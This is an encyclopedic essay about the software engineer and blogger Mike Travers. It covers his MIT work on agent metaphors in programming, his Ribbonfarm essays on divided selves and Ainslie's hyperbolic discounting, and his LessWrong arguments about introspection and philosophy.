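# Mike Travers (mtraven) on rationalism, agency and the Singularity

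## Mike Travers and agents as a metaphor for programs

Mike Travers, who also writes as mtraven, is a software engineer and essayist who has long been interested in what people do when they describe something as an agent, a thing that acts in pursuit of goals. The interest began with programming. In *Programming with Agents*, a doctoral thesis at the MIT Media Lab, Travers (1996) proposed that people would find some programs easier to build and understand if they thought of the parts as small living things with jobs to do. Travers later extended the idea to people and institutions in essays for the blog Ribbonfarm, and objected in comments on the forum LessWrong to views of knowledge and politics common there.

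### Career

Travers took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at MIT in 1986 and stayed on for a master's. *Agar* (Travers 1989), written for that degree, describes an "animal construction kit", software that lets a novice programmer assemble an artificial animal from sensors, muscles and simple computing elements and release it into a simulated world. Apple Computer paid for the work under its Vivarium project, which aimed to let grade-school children build their own animals. Travers first wrote BrainWorks, which used a neural model, and then three versions of Agar, named after the medium in which microbiologists grow cultures. In the most elaborate simulation, ants recruited nestmates to help gather food, and each ant ran on about 40 small programs that Travers called agents.

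Travers completed a doctoral thesis in 1996 under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Mitchel Resnick, who works on programming for children. MIT's catalogue lists it as an M.S. thesis, which looks like a clerical error, since the title page gives the degree as Doctor of Philosophy and also lists the master's degree that Travers already had.

According to a note at the head of *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, one of the Ribbonfarm essays, Travers worked at the company Collaborative Drug Discovery and wrote a blog on "diverse topics" called Omniorthogonal. Several bioinformatics papers carry the name Michael Travers and are probably by the same person. The entry *Michael Travers* on Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, lists the thesis with a 2005 paper on BioLingua, a programming environment for biologists, though the site matches authors automatically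 and can make mistakes. *Groups* (Travers, Paley and colleagues, 2013) describes a spreadsheet whose cells hold genes or metabolites as well as numbers, so that a biologist can turn a list of genes into a list of the pathways they act in without a programmer's help. If the attribution is right, this work continued one aim of the MIT years, to give people who are not programmers some of a programmer's power.

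### Rationalists and Singularitarians

In his LessWrong comments, Travers is arguing with a particular community, which grew up around two blogs. Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006, dealt with systematic errors in human judgment. Its two leading writers were Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong, which opened in 2009 and whose masthead called it "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Its members call themselves rationalists, though their use of the word has little to do with the philosophical school of Descartes. They hold that human reasoning goes wrong in predictable ways and that people can get better at it with practice. The LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* summarizes an early post, *The Martial Art of Rationality*,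 as claiming that rationality is a technique to be trained. Rationalists mostly take their standard of good reasoning from probability theory and decision theory.

Many rationalists have also been Singularitarians, who expect machines more intelligent than people to transform the world and think people should work to make the change go well. Someone can be a rationalist without being a Singularitarian, or the reverse, and people who are both can still disagree about how the change would come. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would become more capable very quickly, a prospect nicknamed "foom", in a long series of blog posts that later became a book.

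Travers developed a view of agents a decade before either blog existed. He was working on how a child might program a video game or an ant colony, and was not thinking about superhuman machines.

### Who is acting in a program?

Such worlds contain many objects that move at once and respond to each other. In the mid-1990s, few programming languages for beginners supported even this, and Travers partly blamed the metaphors behind them.

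Travers takes his theory of metaphor from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who describe a metaphor as a mapping from a familiar domain of knowledge onto an unfamiliar one. For example, people understand electric circuits as water in pipes, with voltage as pressure, a battery as a pump and current as flow. Some mappings work so well that people stop noticing them, and Travers calls these metaphors transparent. Computing has many of them because programmers use metaphors to create artificial worlds, whereas scientists need metaphors that fit the existing world. And because nobody can see the things inside a running computer, there is often no literal word for them, so metaphors such as "stack" and "object" have become their names.

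Travers then goes through five ways of organizing a program and looks for the actor in each. The most basic is the imperative model, in which a program is a list of commands. The statement LET A=B is an order to move a value from one place to another, and like an order in English, it leaves out its subject, which is the computer. Travers traces the computer back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. A "computer" was then a person who did sums on paper, and Turing described a machine that could take over the work. The machine follows instructions as the clerk did, but it doesn't seem alive, because it has no goal of its own and no contact with anything beyond its tape. Travers calls this the "rote instruction follower" and sees it as the basis of most later ideas of what a computer is.

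Functional programs, like spreadsheets, are built from expressions that specify values, and nothing in them acts. Travers points to Playground, a roughly functional system for modeling worlds of moving objects. Users could not tell an object to go forward ten steps and instead had to write formulas for its next x and y coordinates. The designers eventually had to add commands.

Procedural languages split a program into procedures that call one another. Teachers of Logo, a programming language for children, explain this with little people who live in the computer. Each specializes in one procedure and sleeps until someone hires it. If it needs help, it hires another specialist and sleeps until that one finishes. In object-oriented languages the parts are objects, such as a spaceship with a position and a mass, which send each other messages. This makes it natural to think of the spaceship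 as turning itself, rather than of the computer as doing everything.

The constraint model comes closest to what Travers was after. Take the formula for converting Fahrenheit to centigrade:

C = (F − 32) × 5/9

A functional program runs the temperature formula in one direction, converting 68 degrees Fahrenheit to 20 degrees centigrade. A constraint program treats the formula as a relationship to maintain, so the user can also enter 20 as the centigrade value and the system will work back to 68. The diagram in the thesis has padlocks on the constants, because otherwise the system might satisfy the formula by changing the 32. A constraint combines a condition that ought to hold with procedures for making it hold, so it is easy to think of it as a worker with a goal. But most constraint systems left the procedures to a general-purpose solver, and users could not add their own.

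From this survey, Travers concludes that object-oriented languages caught on because a programmer can think of any part of a program as an actor, and that functional languages stayed within a small research community because they don't allow this way of thinking. His explanation fits the situation in 1996, but so would explanations based on commercial backing or the habits of programmers trained on older languages. Mainstream languages have since adopted many functional features.

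### What Travers means by an agent

In his thesis, Travers defines an agent as any component of a program that its designer intends people to see as animate. The component doesn't have to be intelligent or work in any particular way. Because the definition depends on how people are meant to see the component, Travers has to explain what seeing something as animate involves.

Part of the answer comes from experiments on perception. Around 1950 the psychologist Albert Michotte showed people simple shapes moving on a screen. When shape A touched shape B and B moved off at once, viewers saw a collision. When B moved only after a short delay, they saw it move by itself. Later researchers found that six-month-old infants could tell the two events apart. Jean Piaget's interviews with children show how the perception turns into a belief. One child said that a bicycle is alive when it goes and not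 when it stops. Another, asked why the wind might be able to feel, answered, "Because it is it that blows."

Travers interprets that last answer using Minsky's trans-frame, a mental template for an event with slots for the actor, the object, the origin, the destination and so on. The child has a frame for blowing, finds only the wind to fill the actor slot, and then attributes feeling to the wind. In general, a thing seems animate when it can plausibly fill the actor slot. Travers admits that this is slightly circular, since it doesn't explain which things will fit the slot or why.

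A thing fits the agent metaphor better if it is autonomous, purposeful and reactive. Autonomous means that it starts actions without a visible outside cause, purposeful that its actions can succeed or fail, and reactive that it adjusts to what happens around it. These properties can conflict. When a frog catches a fly, it both starts an action and merely responds to the fly. One could also tell the story with the fly as the actor, causing its own death by triggering the frog. That version is odd but, in Travers's view, just as valid, and in it the frog is no longer autonomous.

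Travers concludes that animacy is better understood as a way of thinking than as a category of things. The world may be "a unified flux of physical causation", but people can't think of it that way in everyday life. They divide the flux into actions, each with a beginning and a doer, to make it manageable. Travers says the division between the living and the mechanical exists in our theories of the world, not in the world itself.

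An animate metaphor describes a program or other inanimate thing as if it were alive and wanted something. It lets people use what they already know about creatures with purposes to think about what a complicated thing is for, without first knowing how it works.

On whether such metaphors help people learn, Travers cites the psychologist Richard Mayer, who gave novice programmers a picture of the computer with ticket windows for input and output, a scoreboard for memory and a to-do list for the program. They did better on tests than novices who got a more literal technical account, especially on problems that went beyond the lessons, and they gained more when they saw the picture before the lessons than after. These results support metaphors in general, but Mayer did not test animate ones. A study by Sayeki is more relevant to those. People solved geometry problems much faster when the figure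 had a cartoon head on it, apparently because they could map the problem onto their own bodies. Neither experiment involved programs made of agents, and Travers lists what novices can do with agents among the questions for further research.

### Minsky's Society of Mind

The idea of building something complicated out of agents comes from Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a large collection of processes, none intelligent by itself. Minsky called each process an agent and required that it be simple enough to understand on its own. He called a group of agents an agency when considering only what it accomplishes as a unit. The same part of the mind can therefore be an agent or an agency, depending on whether one is looking at its workings or its function.

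Travers had sketched such a program in his Agar thesis, in a fantasy set in a 1998 classroom. A girl named Irene wants her simulated raccoon, Roger, to wash his food before he eats it. When he starts to eat, she stops him, scrolls back through a record of his activity to the point where he picked up the food, and notes which agents were involved. She then arranges for the eating agent to switch on a washing agent, which activates one agent that finds water and another that dunks the food, so no single agent handles all of the washing. The task turns out to be harder than she thought, because Roger has to find his way to a river, grasp food of different shapes, and know when to stop looking for water and eat the food dirty.

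The 1996 thesis borrows Minsky's style of thinking more than his theory. Minsky wanted to explain minds, while Travers wanted a good way to write programs, so the thesis leaves out most of Minsky's ideas about how minds represent knowledge. By the 1990s, most people in computing used "agent" to mean a semi-intelligent program seen from outside, nearly the opposite of Minsky's meaning. Travers used the word more loosely, for any process or component that people are meant to understand in animate terms.

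Travers adds explicit goals. An ordinary procedure's purpose is in the programmer's head, but an agent with an explicit goal contains a description of the state it should bring about, in a form the computer can check. The agent runs when its goal is unsatisfied. Afterwards it can test whether the action worked, and a superior agent can use the result to choose among subordinates that pursue the same goal by different methods. The agent can also keep monitoring a goal it has already achieved and detect when another agent undoes the work.

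### LiveWorld, and a quarrel over a button

To try these ideas out, Travers built LiveWorld, a visual programming environment written in an extension of Lisp. Everything in it appears on the screen as a box, and boxes can contain other boxes. A turtle is a box, for example, and its color is a smaller box inside it. Users usually clone an existing box, change what they want, and put the copy into a larger box. To add a sensor to an animal, they put a sensor box inside the animal's box. Boxes that represent moving figures are kept in a "theater", which shows them both as pictures on a stage and as a cast of boxes that users can inspect. A special box called an anima makes the box around it move by repeatedly sending it a message to take another step. Many animas run at the same time, and Travers built agents on top of them.

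LiveWorld was the base for three agent languages. Travers describes Simple Agents and Goal Agents as computationally fairly trivial demonstrations of the main ideas, and Dynamic Agents as more powerful and general. Dynamic Agents had to handle sequences of actions, which Agar did not really support. An animal can get by acting on whichever drive is strongest, but a program that stacks blocks into a tower has to place them in the right order.

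When a program consists of many parts with separate goals, the parts will interfere with each other. The thesis gives an example from Nose Goblins, a 1993 prototype and one of LiveWorld's predecessors, in which agents helped a user lay out graphics on a screen. One agent, Ren, has the goal of aligning the right edges of two buttons, labeled "Beep" and "Whistle". A second agent has a different goal for the same layout. Each agent has a method for achieving its goal, but when one acts, it defeats the other's goal. The system can detect this conflict because both goals are explicit.

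Nose Goblins then turned the clash into a comic strip. The first two panels showed the two agents' goals, and the last two showed one agent interfering with the other's goal and the resulting conflict. The agents were animated cartoon characters that showed the state of their goals through their emotions. A character looked happy if its goal was satisfied, unhappy if it was not, and angry if another agent was in the way. The story stopped at the angry panel, and the user had to decide what should happen. The system stored the decision in a library of cases and used it in later conflicts.

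The two agents never negotiate with each other, and neither do the agents in some of the thesis's other systems. Agar's designer had to wire inhibitory links between conflicting agents so that one suppressed the other. In Rodney Brooks's robots, higher layers of control override lower ones according to fixed priorities. The agents have goals, or at least drives, but a person outside the system decides which goal takes priority.

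### Objections to animate metaphors

Travers spends a good part of the thesis on objections to the metaphor. The most common is overattribution, in which people carry over parts of the metaphor that aren't true. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed simple imaginary vehicles that steer toward a stimulus by feedback. People naturally say that such a vehicle wants to reach the stimulus, though it does not know that it wants anything and need not feel disappointed if it fails. Physical metaphors can mislead in the same way. Students who had learned that a variable is like a box thought that LET A=2 followed by LET B=A moved the 2 out of A and into B, leaving A empty. People who learn a metaphor therefore also have to learn its limits. Logo teachers dealt with this by telling children that the little people in the computer are particularly dumb.

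Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who wanted programming to be a branch of mathematics, would have forbidden such talk in the classroom. He argued that because people exist and act in time, anyone who pictures a program as a person will try to follow what it does from moment to moment, which he considered a tremendous waste of mental effort. He also held that computing was so radically new that students should approach it with a blank mind, without comparing it to anything familiar. Travers calls this view "wildly wrong" and replies that mathematics is itself full of metaphors, since functions have slopes and can be well-behaved. This reply works against the demand for a blank mind, but less well against the narrower complaint about following a program through time. A program with many agents running at once has many possible orders of events, and somebody who pictures it as a crowd of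 agents may grasp the general idea quickly but still miss the one order in which it fails.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked colleagues for giving their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which imply an ability that nobody has shown the program to have. Travers accepts that this is a danger but doesn't fully answer the objection. He thinks AI cannot do without such language, and recommends constant self-criticism as the only safeguard.

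Critics had also charged Minsky with explaining the mind by means of homunculi, little men in the head who would need minds of their own. Travers relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that the serious content of such a theory is its account of how the homunculi interact and form coalitions or hierarchies. This defense works as long as each homunculus is much simpler than the whole it helps to explain, as Minsky's definition of an agent requires.

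Travers declines to take a side on whether a computer could ever really think or have intentions, and calls the debate "often sterile". The thesis relies only on the more modest point that an agent's autonomy may be superficial, since no action really happens all by itself, and that the programmer who builds an agent has to be able to see it both as something that acts and as a mechanism triggered by outside conditions.

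## Why Travers doubts that a person is a single agent

In the 1996 thesis Travers asked who acts in a program, and in *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, a Ribbonfarm essay from November 2012, asked the same question about people. Science treats brains and bodies as machinery that obeys the laws of physics, while everyday life depends on choices, selves and values. Most people cope by holding both views and switching between them, and Travers doesn't object. A scientist can be a materialist at the lab bench and still treat colleagues as more than machines. But Travers also wanted to know what people could do with the idea of agency, the capacity to act, once they stopped taking it for granted.

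### A necessary fiction

Travers had already argued in the thesis that people split a flux of physical causes into actions and doers to make it manageable. The essay extends this argument to human beings. Travers quotes Stuart Kauffman: "In physics there are only happenings, no doings." Grammar makes people more likely to see doings anyway, because a normal sentence has a place for whoever acts. People say that a bank forecloses on a house or that Apple releases a phone. Travers concludes that agency is more plausibly a way of talking about events than a basic feature of the universe, and that if it is a fiction, it is a necessary one.

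The argument shows that agency isn't fundamental, but not that it is fictional. Recessions aren't part of physics either, but they are real, and people lose their jobs in them. Travers seems to partly agree. Later in the essay they call it "manifestly silly" to deny that minds and selves exist, and by the end they settle on the word "semifiction".

In the comments, Venkatesh Rao, who founded Ribbonfarm, proposed locating agency wherever random numbers enter a model of a system. Travers answered, with an argument borrowed from Minsky, that random processes can control a person just as deterministic ones can, and neither makes the person free. For Travers, agency depends on whether a thing is complicated enough that outside observers need an agent-like model of it. Another reader worried that this made agency too arbitrary a concept for science. Travers did not reply to this directly, but his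 answer to Rao suggests a reply, which is that whether observers need such a model depends partly on the thing being modeled.

People act against their own stated interests, which philosophers call akrasia. Some voluntary actions seem to begin before the person is aware of them, and innocent people sometimes confess to crimes. Travers concludes from this and from Freud that a person is a bundle of fairly independent behaviors, which the person holds together by telling stories about them before and after they happen. False confessions are weak evidence for this, because a single agent could also be wrong about what it had done. Conflict between motives is better evidence, and Travers gave it the most attention the following year.

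### Nine ways to move agency around

In programming, "refactoring" means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Refactoring agency means describing the same events with a different account of who is acting. Travers lists nine patterns for doing this, gives a use and a danger for almost every one, and calls the list a grab-bag of tricks.

Splitting treats one agent as several. Saint Paul did this when he wrote that the sin dwelling in him, not he himself, did the evil he didn't want to do. Since everyone already talks like this, Travers thinks people should get good at it by naming their subselves and keeping track of them. The danger is that the practice might make a person less integrated.

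Clumping is the reverse, treating many people as one agent. Travers heard a radio report that Pakistan was becoming America's enemy, and found it strange that a whole country could have an opinion. One faction had probably begun to outweigh another. Such talk can be self-fulfilling, most horribly in war. Because people clump so readily, it is useful to undo the clumping and look for the factions. Conspiracy theorists clump too much and see a coordinated group where there is none.

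In crosscutting, the agent is an interest that runs across individuals. Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" is the main example, since copies of a gene are spread over many bodies and share each body with thousands of other genes. Looking for this pattern can reveal agents nobody had thought of, but it also attracts cranks with a secret explanation of everything, and Travers counts Marxism among such explanations. Rao thought crosscutting was a catch-all category. Travers conceded it was a bit miscellaneous, but said the selfish gene didn't fit anywhere else.

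Inversion is an exercise that swaps the doer of an action with the thing it is done to. Musicians say that the music played the band, and Travers sometimes felt that the essay was writing him. The exercise teaches humility and makes people notice what is pushing them, which they have to do before they can resist it. People who overdo it may come to feel like helpless victims.

Pervasiveness means seeing agency throughout the world. Kevin Kelly, in *What Technology Wants*, attributes a single will to technology, while the sociologist Bruno Latour imagines a parliament of things with many wills. Mystics and drug users report joy from such visions, which Travers allows may be delusions. The same way of thinking also leads people to fear technology as one hostile mind. Elimination means describing the world without agency, as macroeconomists do when they model an economy without following individuals.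 It can reduce moral anger, but someone who applies it consistently has to give up the idea of responsibility too.

An acephalous, or headless, description presents a group as members without a leader. Ant colonies work without one, and Travers thinks that presidents and chief executives control much less than people suppose. Taking this kind of description too far causes alienation, and groups that really have no leader struggle to coordinate.

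The religious pattern gives agency to gods. Travers follows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson in seeing gods as tools for imagining the larger agency of a social group. Someone who gives God the credit can also give God the responsibility, which may be a relief. Travers grew up a firm materialist but finds it useful to ask what they would pray for if there were a god. They consider the dangers of religion too well known to list. Externalization gives agency to a tool, such as a to-do list. This saves effort, but people can forget what the tasks were for, and a list shared by a group is harder to ignore and can become oppressive.

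Suppose somebody means to eat a handful of potato chips and eats the whole bag. Travers gives only the inverted description, in which the chips do something to the eater. Under splitting, the part of the person that wanted salt beat the part that wanted to be healthy. Under elimination, nobody did anything. The sight of the bag and low blood sugar set off a movement of the arm, and each mouthful set off the next. All three descriptions fit the same physical events, but they suggest different remedies. Inversion suggests not keeping chips in the house, splitting suggests bargaining with the part that wants salt, and elimination suggests having lunch earlier.

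One commenter attributed the benefit to people being very good at thinking about other people, so that turning a problem into a social one lets them use that skill. Travers agreed, and had already found that treating distractions as agents made them easier to dismiss. Travers cited the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that people often fail in its abstract form but solve when they have to find who is breaking a social rule. The task shows that people reason well about cheats, but not that treating a temptation as an agent helps them resist it. Travers added that some problems get easier when one does the reverse and takes the agents out.

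This doesn't make "several agents" a truer description of a person than "one agent". If agency is a way of talking, a person may use whichever description helps. Travers made a stronger claim in 2013.

### Ainslie and the quarrel with one's later self

Travers wrote six more posts in 2013 as a "blogging resident" at Ribbonfarm. *So I Shall be Written, So I Shall be Performed* suggests that selves are partly roles that people make up and perform. *The Government Within*, published in October, makes the fullest case that a person is divided. It begins with doubts about self-help. Productivity methods promise to help people reach their goals more effectively, but Travers asks how anyone can will themselves to have more will, where the goals came from, and how a person would know when to drop one. A commenter added that preferences change because new information keeps coming in, so someone with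 unlimited willpower would just be stubborn.

Travers then turns to George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who worked on addiction and whose book *Breakdown of Will* appeared in 2001. Ainslie starts from how people value rewards that they have to wait for. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. Ainslie argues that people and animals discount hyperbolically, so that value falls steeply over the first stretch of waiting and slowly after that. A simple version of the curve is:

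value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a person can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15.

| Judged on | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 100 |
| Day 6 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Day 9 | 25 | 14.3 | 50 |

The payments haven't changed and the person has learned nothing new, but the preference has reversed. An exponential discounter's preference would not reverse. If each day of delay takes off a tenth of the value, the 100 is worth about 1.18 times as much as the 50 on every day up to day 10. If each day takes off a fifth, the 50 is worth more on all of those days, so the person is impatient but consistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that only exponential discounting has this consistency.

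So the hyperbolic chooser isn't a utility maximizer, in the sense of an agent that always follows one consistent ranking of outcomes. Any fixed ranking would put one of the two payments first, and would then be wrong on either day 0 or day 9. One formula predicts every choice, but the ranking it gives changes as the days pass. The chooser can also lose money this way. Someone who holds the claim to 50 would pay 1 on day 0 to swap it for the 100, then pay 1 on day 9 to swap back, and end up with the original claim and 2 less.

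In a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, the philosopher Scott-Kakures (2002) quotes an informal demonstration. When Ainslie asks a room of people to choose between an imaginary $100 now and $200 in three years, more than half usually take the $100. When the choice is between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, almost everyone waits for the $200. This reversal alone doesn't prove that the discount curve is a hyperbola, because other models can produce it too, including one in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) in which discounting varies at random.

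People who know they will change their minds can prepare for it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and some drinkers take a drug that makes alcohol sickening. On day 0 the chooser in the example would give up as much as about 1.7 to make the 50 unavailable. Ainslie is more interested in personal rules such as "no dessert", which don't remove the temptation. Travers wonders how a purely mental act can bind someone who will later want to break the rule.

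Ainslie's answer is that a rule makes a person choose between whole series of rewards. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every ten days. On day 8, two days before the first 50, the 50 is worth 16.7 to the person and the 100 is worth 12.5. But over five rounds, the larger rewards are worth a total of 26.3 and the smaller ones 25.4. By day 9 the first 50 is so close that the larger rewards are worth more only if the person counts at least 17 rounds. Exponential discounters would gain nothing from such a rule, since they would prefer the same reward in every round.

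But a still better plan is always available, which is to take the 50 this once and keep the rule from then on. On day 8 that plan scores 30.5. It fails only if the person expects one lapse to lead to others, so keeping a rule depends on what people predict about themselves. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person at different times. In this game, two players do better over time by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Scott-Kakures questions, as the philosopher Michael Bratman did earlier, whether yesterday's abstinence gives me a reason to abstain today, though it may be evidence that I will.

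In this model the self exists mainly to make and enforce such bargains. Travers compares it to a prime minister, who has little power of their own but has become the public face of the strongest faction. Travers admits to not quite understanding how the bargaining produces a self, and so to being unable to judge whether the theory is believable. Travers overstates the case in claiming that people with consistent preferences would need nothing that looked like decision-making. They would not need to bargain with themselves, but they would still have to work out their options and how each might turn out.

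In the worked example, a person on one day is divided from the same person on another, but on any single day they have one ranking and follow it. Freud and Minsky described a mind in conflict at a single moment, as do many people who reach for a drink while believing they shouldn't. Scott-Kakures, citing the philosopher Jon Elster, notes that readers who wanted an explanation of that experience will be disappointed. Ainslie replies that the belief "I shouldn't" is a move in the bargaining, a weak personal rule that is losing.

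### Are the reversals only mistakes?

Many economists would say that a person can have one consistent set of goals and still pursue it badly, so that inconsistent choices show errors rather than multiple sets of goals. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, provide good evidence for this. They found that hyperbolic choices were associated with inconsistency and with people's uncertainty about their own answers, and that the pattern got stronger when they made the problems more complex. It also appeared almost unchanged in tasks that needed similar calculations but involved no waiting. This is a problem for Ainslie, because impatience can't explain a pattern that appears when nobody has to wait.

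*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025), the journal version of the study, states its hypothesis for discount rates over money. Ainslie's theory also has to cover people like the writer John Cheever, whose journals record that he was disgusted by his drinking but reached for the whiskey bottle every day at noon. Trouble with compound interest does not explain his behavior. Pigeons will also act in advance to block a temptation.

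Poor foresight might still explain some of these cases. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson imagine perfectly patient people whose guesses about the value of future events are less accurate the further off the events are. Sensible people would then give less weight to their guesses about the distant future and stay closer to a prior expectation. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, they behave as if they discounted by 1/(1 + αt), where t is the delay and α sets the curve's steepness. With α equal to 1 and time in days, this is the curve in the example above. So someone with a single goal and no impatience could appear to have Ainslie's divided preferences.

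The reversals alone therefore can't show that a person has many goals. But anyone who calls some choices mistakes has to know which goals are the real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who try to recover a person's true preferences assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The econ within or the econ above* suggests defining true preferences without an inner agent, as those that would satisfy standards of structural rationality, which roughly means coherence among a person's attitudes.

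Calling Cheever's drinking a "mistake" seems fair, since he condemned it both before and after. The word fits less well when a person has wanted for years both to do ambitious work and to be at home with young children, and has never settled how to weigh one against the other. That conflict doesn't come from a miscalculation or depend on the shape of a discount curve. Travers's doubt that a person is a single agent is more convincing there than in the cases Ainslie measured.

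### Why morality asks for one self

Travers (2013) asked in the last residency post, *Morality for Exploded Minds*, why the idea of a single self is so hard to give up. Part of the answer is practical, since the state keeps one tax record for each citizen, an employer expects the same person to turn up every day, and friends want promises kept. A promise connects the person who makes it to the one who must keep it later. Kevin, a commenter on the October post, had already suggested that pressure from other people might do as much to produce a self as bargaining over time, though he did not know how to measure the two.

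The other part is moral. Travers cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that every known society treats the soul as sacred, and observes that ordinary moral reasoning needs someone who makes choices and can take the credit or blame for them. Travers therefore thinks that people who see an attack on the single self as an attack on morality are right that it interferes with such reasoning.

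Travers's alternative starts from the Golden Rule, in Rabbi Hillel's version: "What is hateful to you, do not do to another". To follow it, a person needs models of themselves and of the other person, and has to treat the two alike. Travers thinks people build both models together, by mirroring those around them, and that compassion comes naturally because the two models never fully separate. Relying on mirroring also limits compassion, since people can mirror a neighbor but not seven billion strangers.

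This view explains kindness better than it explains blame. One reader asked how a society could have agency, which seems to require that it be culpable as a unit, if even a single mind isn't unified. Another replied that people might need the idea of culpability to understand the world, even if it isn't a fundamental part of the world. Ainslie's model suggests a more definite answer, though Travers doesn't draw it. Someone who tells all their friends that they are giving up smoking has more to lose by smoking a cigarette. Holding the whole person responsible may work the same way, by giving each passing interest a stake in what the others do.

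Travers suggests that although people can't escape the duties of being a person, they can hold a looser idea of who they are and let different agents take charge at different times. One reader described a man who had tried something like this. He divided himself into eight agents, gave each of them whole days to run, and scored the results, but more or less gave up after a year and a half, when he fell in love. Travers also mentioned Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a group of parts, which he found interesting but somewhat alarming. Some rationalists later took it up. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* describes how its writer kept hearing about the therapy from people inside and outside the rationalist community, but twice read the Wikipedia page and decided that it was nonsense. He reconsidered only after a training course at the Center for Applied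 Rationality, an organization that grew out of that community.

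## Travers's objections to rationalist views of knowledge and politics

In comments on LessWrong, Travers doubted that people can look inward and see what goes on in their own minds. Internal Family Systems depends on this ability, because it asks people to report what their parts want, as did many rationalists' hope of correcting their biases by learning to notice them. Travers also objected to how rationalists on LessWrong treated philosophy and politics. Most of the comments are short and some are jokes, so they often leave the argument unfinished.

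### Can people notice their own biases?

In 2011 the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, posted an essay on LessWrong about how badly people explain their own behavior. *Teaching Introspection*, a reply to it, suggested that they could learn to do better. The writer, a swimming teacher, had noticed that beginners can't tell where their feet are going until an instructor watches and corrects them, and thought a teacher with the right exercises might do the same for thinking. In one experiment, people who had been thinking about oceans and moons tended to choose Tide as their detergent. Nobody can feel that happening, but the writer hoped that with practice people might come to recognize what a bias feels like.

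Travers answered that Alexander's essay showed introspection to be "literally impossible". In his view, people have no better access to their own brain processes than to a stranger's. They can build models of themselves and notice patterns in their behavior, but he thought the word "introspection" wrongly suggests they have a magic eye that turns inward.

Other readers thought this went too far. One had learned to recognize a distinct feeling for each kind of rationalization. Another pointed out that Alexander had described untrained people who were sure they knew themselves. When these people heard about cognitive dissonance, the tendency to adjust one's beliefs to fit one's actions, they agreed that it probably affected the other subjects but not them. Their response is weak evidence about what training could do. A third suggested that someone who wonders why they bought a blue car can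 imagine it in another color and see whether they still want it.

Travers then conceded having exaggerated. In the revised view, people can introspect weakly, though "reflection" is a better word for it, and "we are in a strong sense strangers to ourselves". The first version had confused a mental process with its result. Someone with a toothache knows about it in a way that a stranger doesn't, even though neither can observe the nerve signals. Still, others share Travers's doubts about introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that people can't directly detect their mental states, or at least don't do so in some standard cases of introspection.

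Even if the strong version were true and rationalists had to give up hope of feeling a bias as it happens, they could still correct their biases. They could write down predictions, note how sure they were, and check the results. Someone who gets only 60 right out of 100 predictions made with 80 percent confidence is overconfident and can lower the next estimates.

On the weak version, such a feeling is evidence, and its strength depends on its track record. Suppose a person rationalizes half of their decisions, and gets a certain uneasy feeling in 60 percent of those cases and 30 percent of the others. The feeling then raises the chance that a decision is a rationalization from 50 to 67 percent, and its absence lowers the chance to 36 percent. That would be useful, but the person can't learn the 60 and 30 percent figures by introspection alone, because that requires knowing which decisions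 really were rationalizations.

The comparison with swimming fails here because a coach can see a swimmer's feet, but nobody can see a thought. One commenter recalled that psychologists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries trained people to report the contents of their consciousness, and that laboratories with different methods had trouble reproducing each other's results. The trainees may have learned to experience what their teachers expected. This problem is more serious for the proposal than the one Travers raised, because it remains even if introspection is possible.

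### Does philosophy need evidence?

Travers also defended philosophy on LessWrong, where many members thought little of it. Luke Muehlhauser made the case against it in his 2011 post *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*. He complained that continental philosophers often don't try to be clear, and that analytic philosophers, who do, rely on intuitions without asking how the brain produces them. He advised people to look for answers in cognitive science or AI first, partly because, he argued, nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. McDermott's complaint about programs with names like UNDERSTAND suggests that programmers can easily do this. But Muehlhauser also thought that many important problems are philosophical, and wanted people to do philosophy better rather than give it up.

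Posting as mtraven, Travers agreed that much of analytic philosophy and AI puts formal terms on top of unexamined everyday ideas. Travers had more hope for continental philosophy, while allowing that perhaps 99 percent of it was bad. Travers thought it could offer new perspectives to readers who made the effort, and compared complaining about its language to visiting Europe and complaining that people don't speak English. Travers also warned that people who dismiss philosophy often end up repeating work that philosophers did long ago.

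A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, whom other readers identified as the philosopher David Chalmers, saw some good in the isolation that Travers complained about. He wrote that people who work in isolation make mistakes and reinvent things, but also come up with new ideas. He had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory to five leading decision theorists, and those who replied had not grasped its main idea, which he blamed on the paper being unclear. So the isolation also made it harder for philosophers to learn from LessWrong.

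In another exchange, Travers argued with someone who wanted philosophical claims to rest on evidence. Travers replied that philosophy provides "alternate points of view", not claims that evidence can prove or disprove. Travers added that the demand for evidence is itself a philosophy, and must rest on something else because no evidence can support it. The opponent asked what that was, and what separates philosophy from nonsense or fiction if it doesn't rest on evidence. "Hell, how would I know?" Travers wrote, then suggested "thinking" for the sake of argument. Travers said philosophy differs from nonsense in that people think it makes sense.

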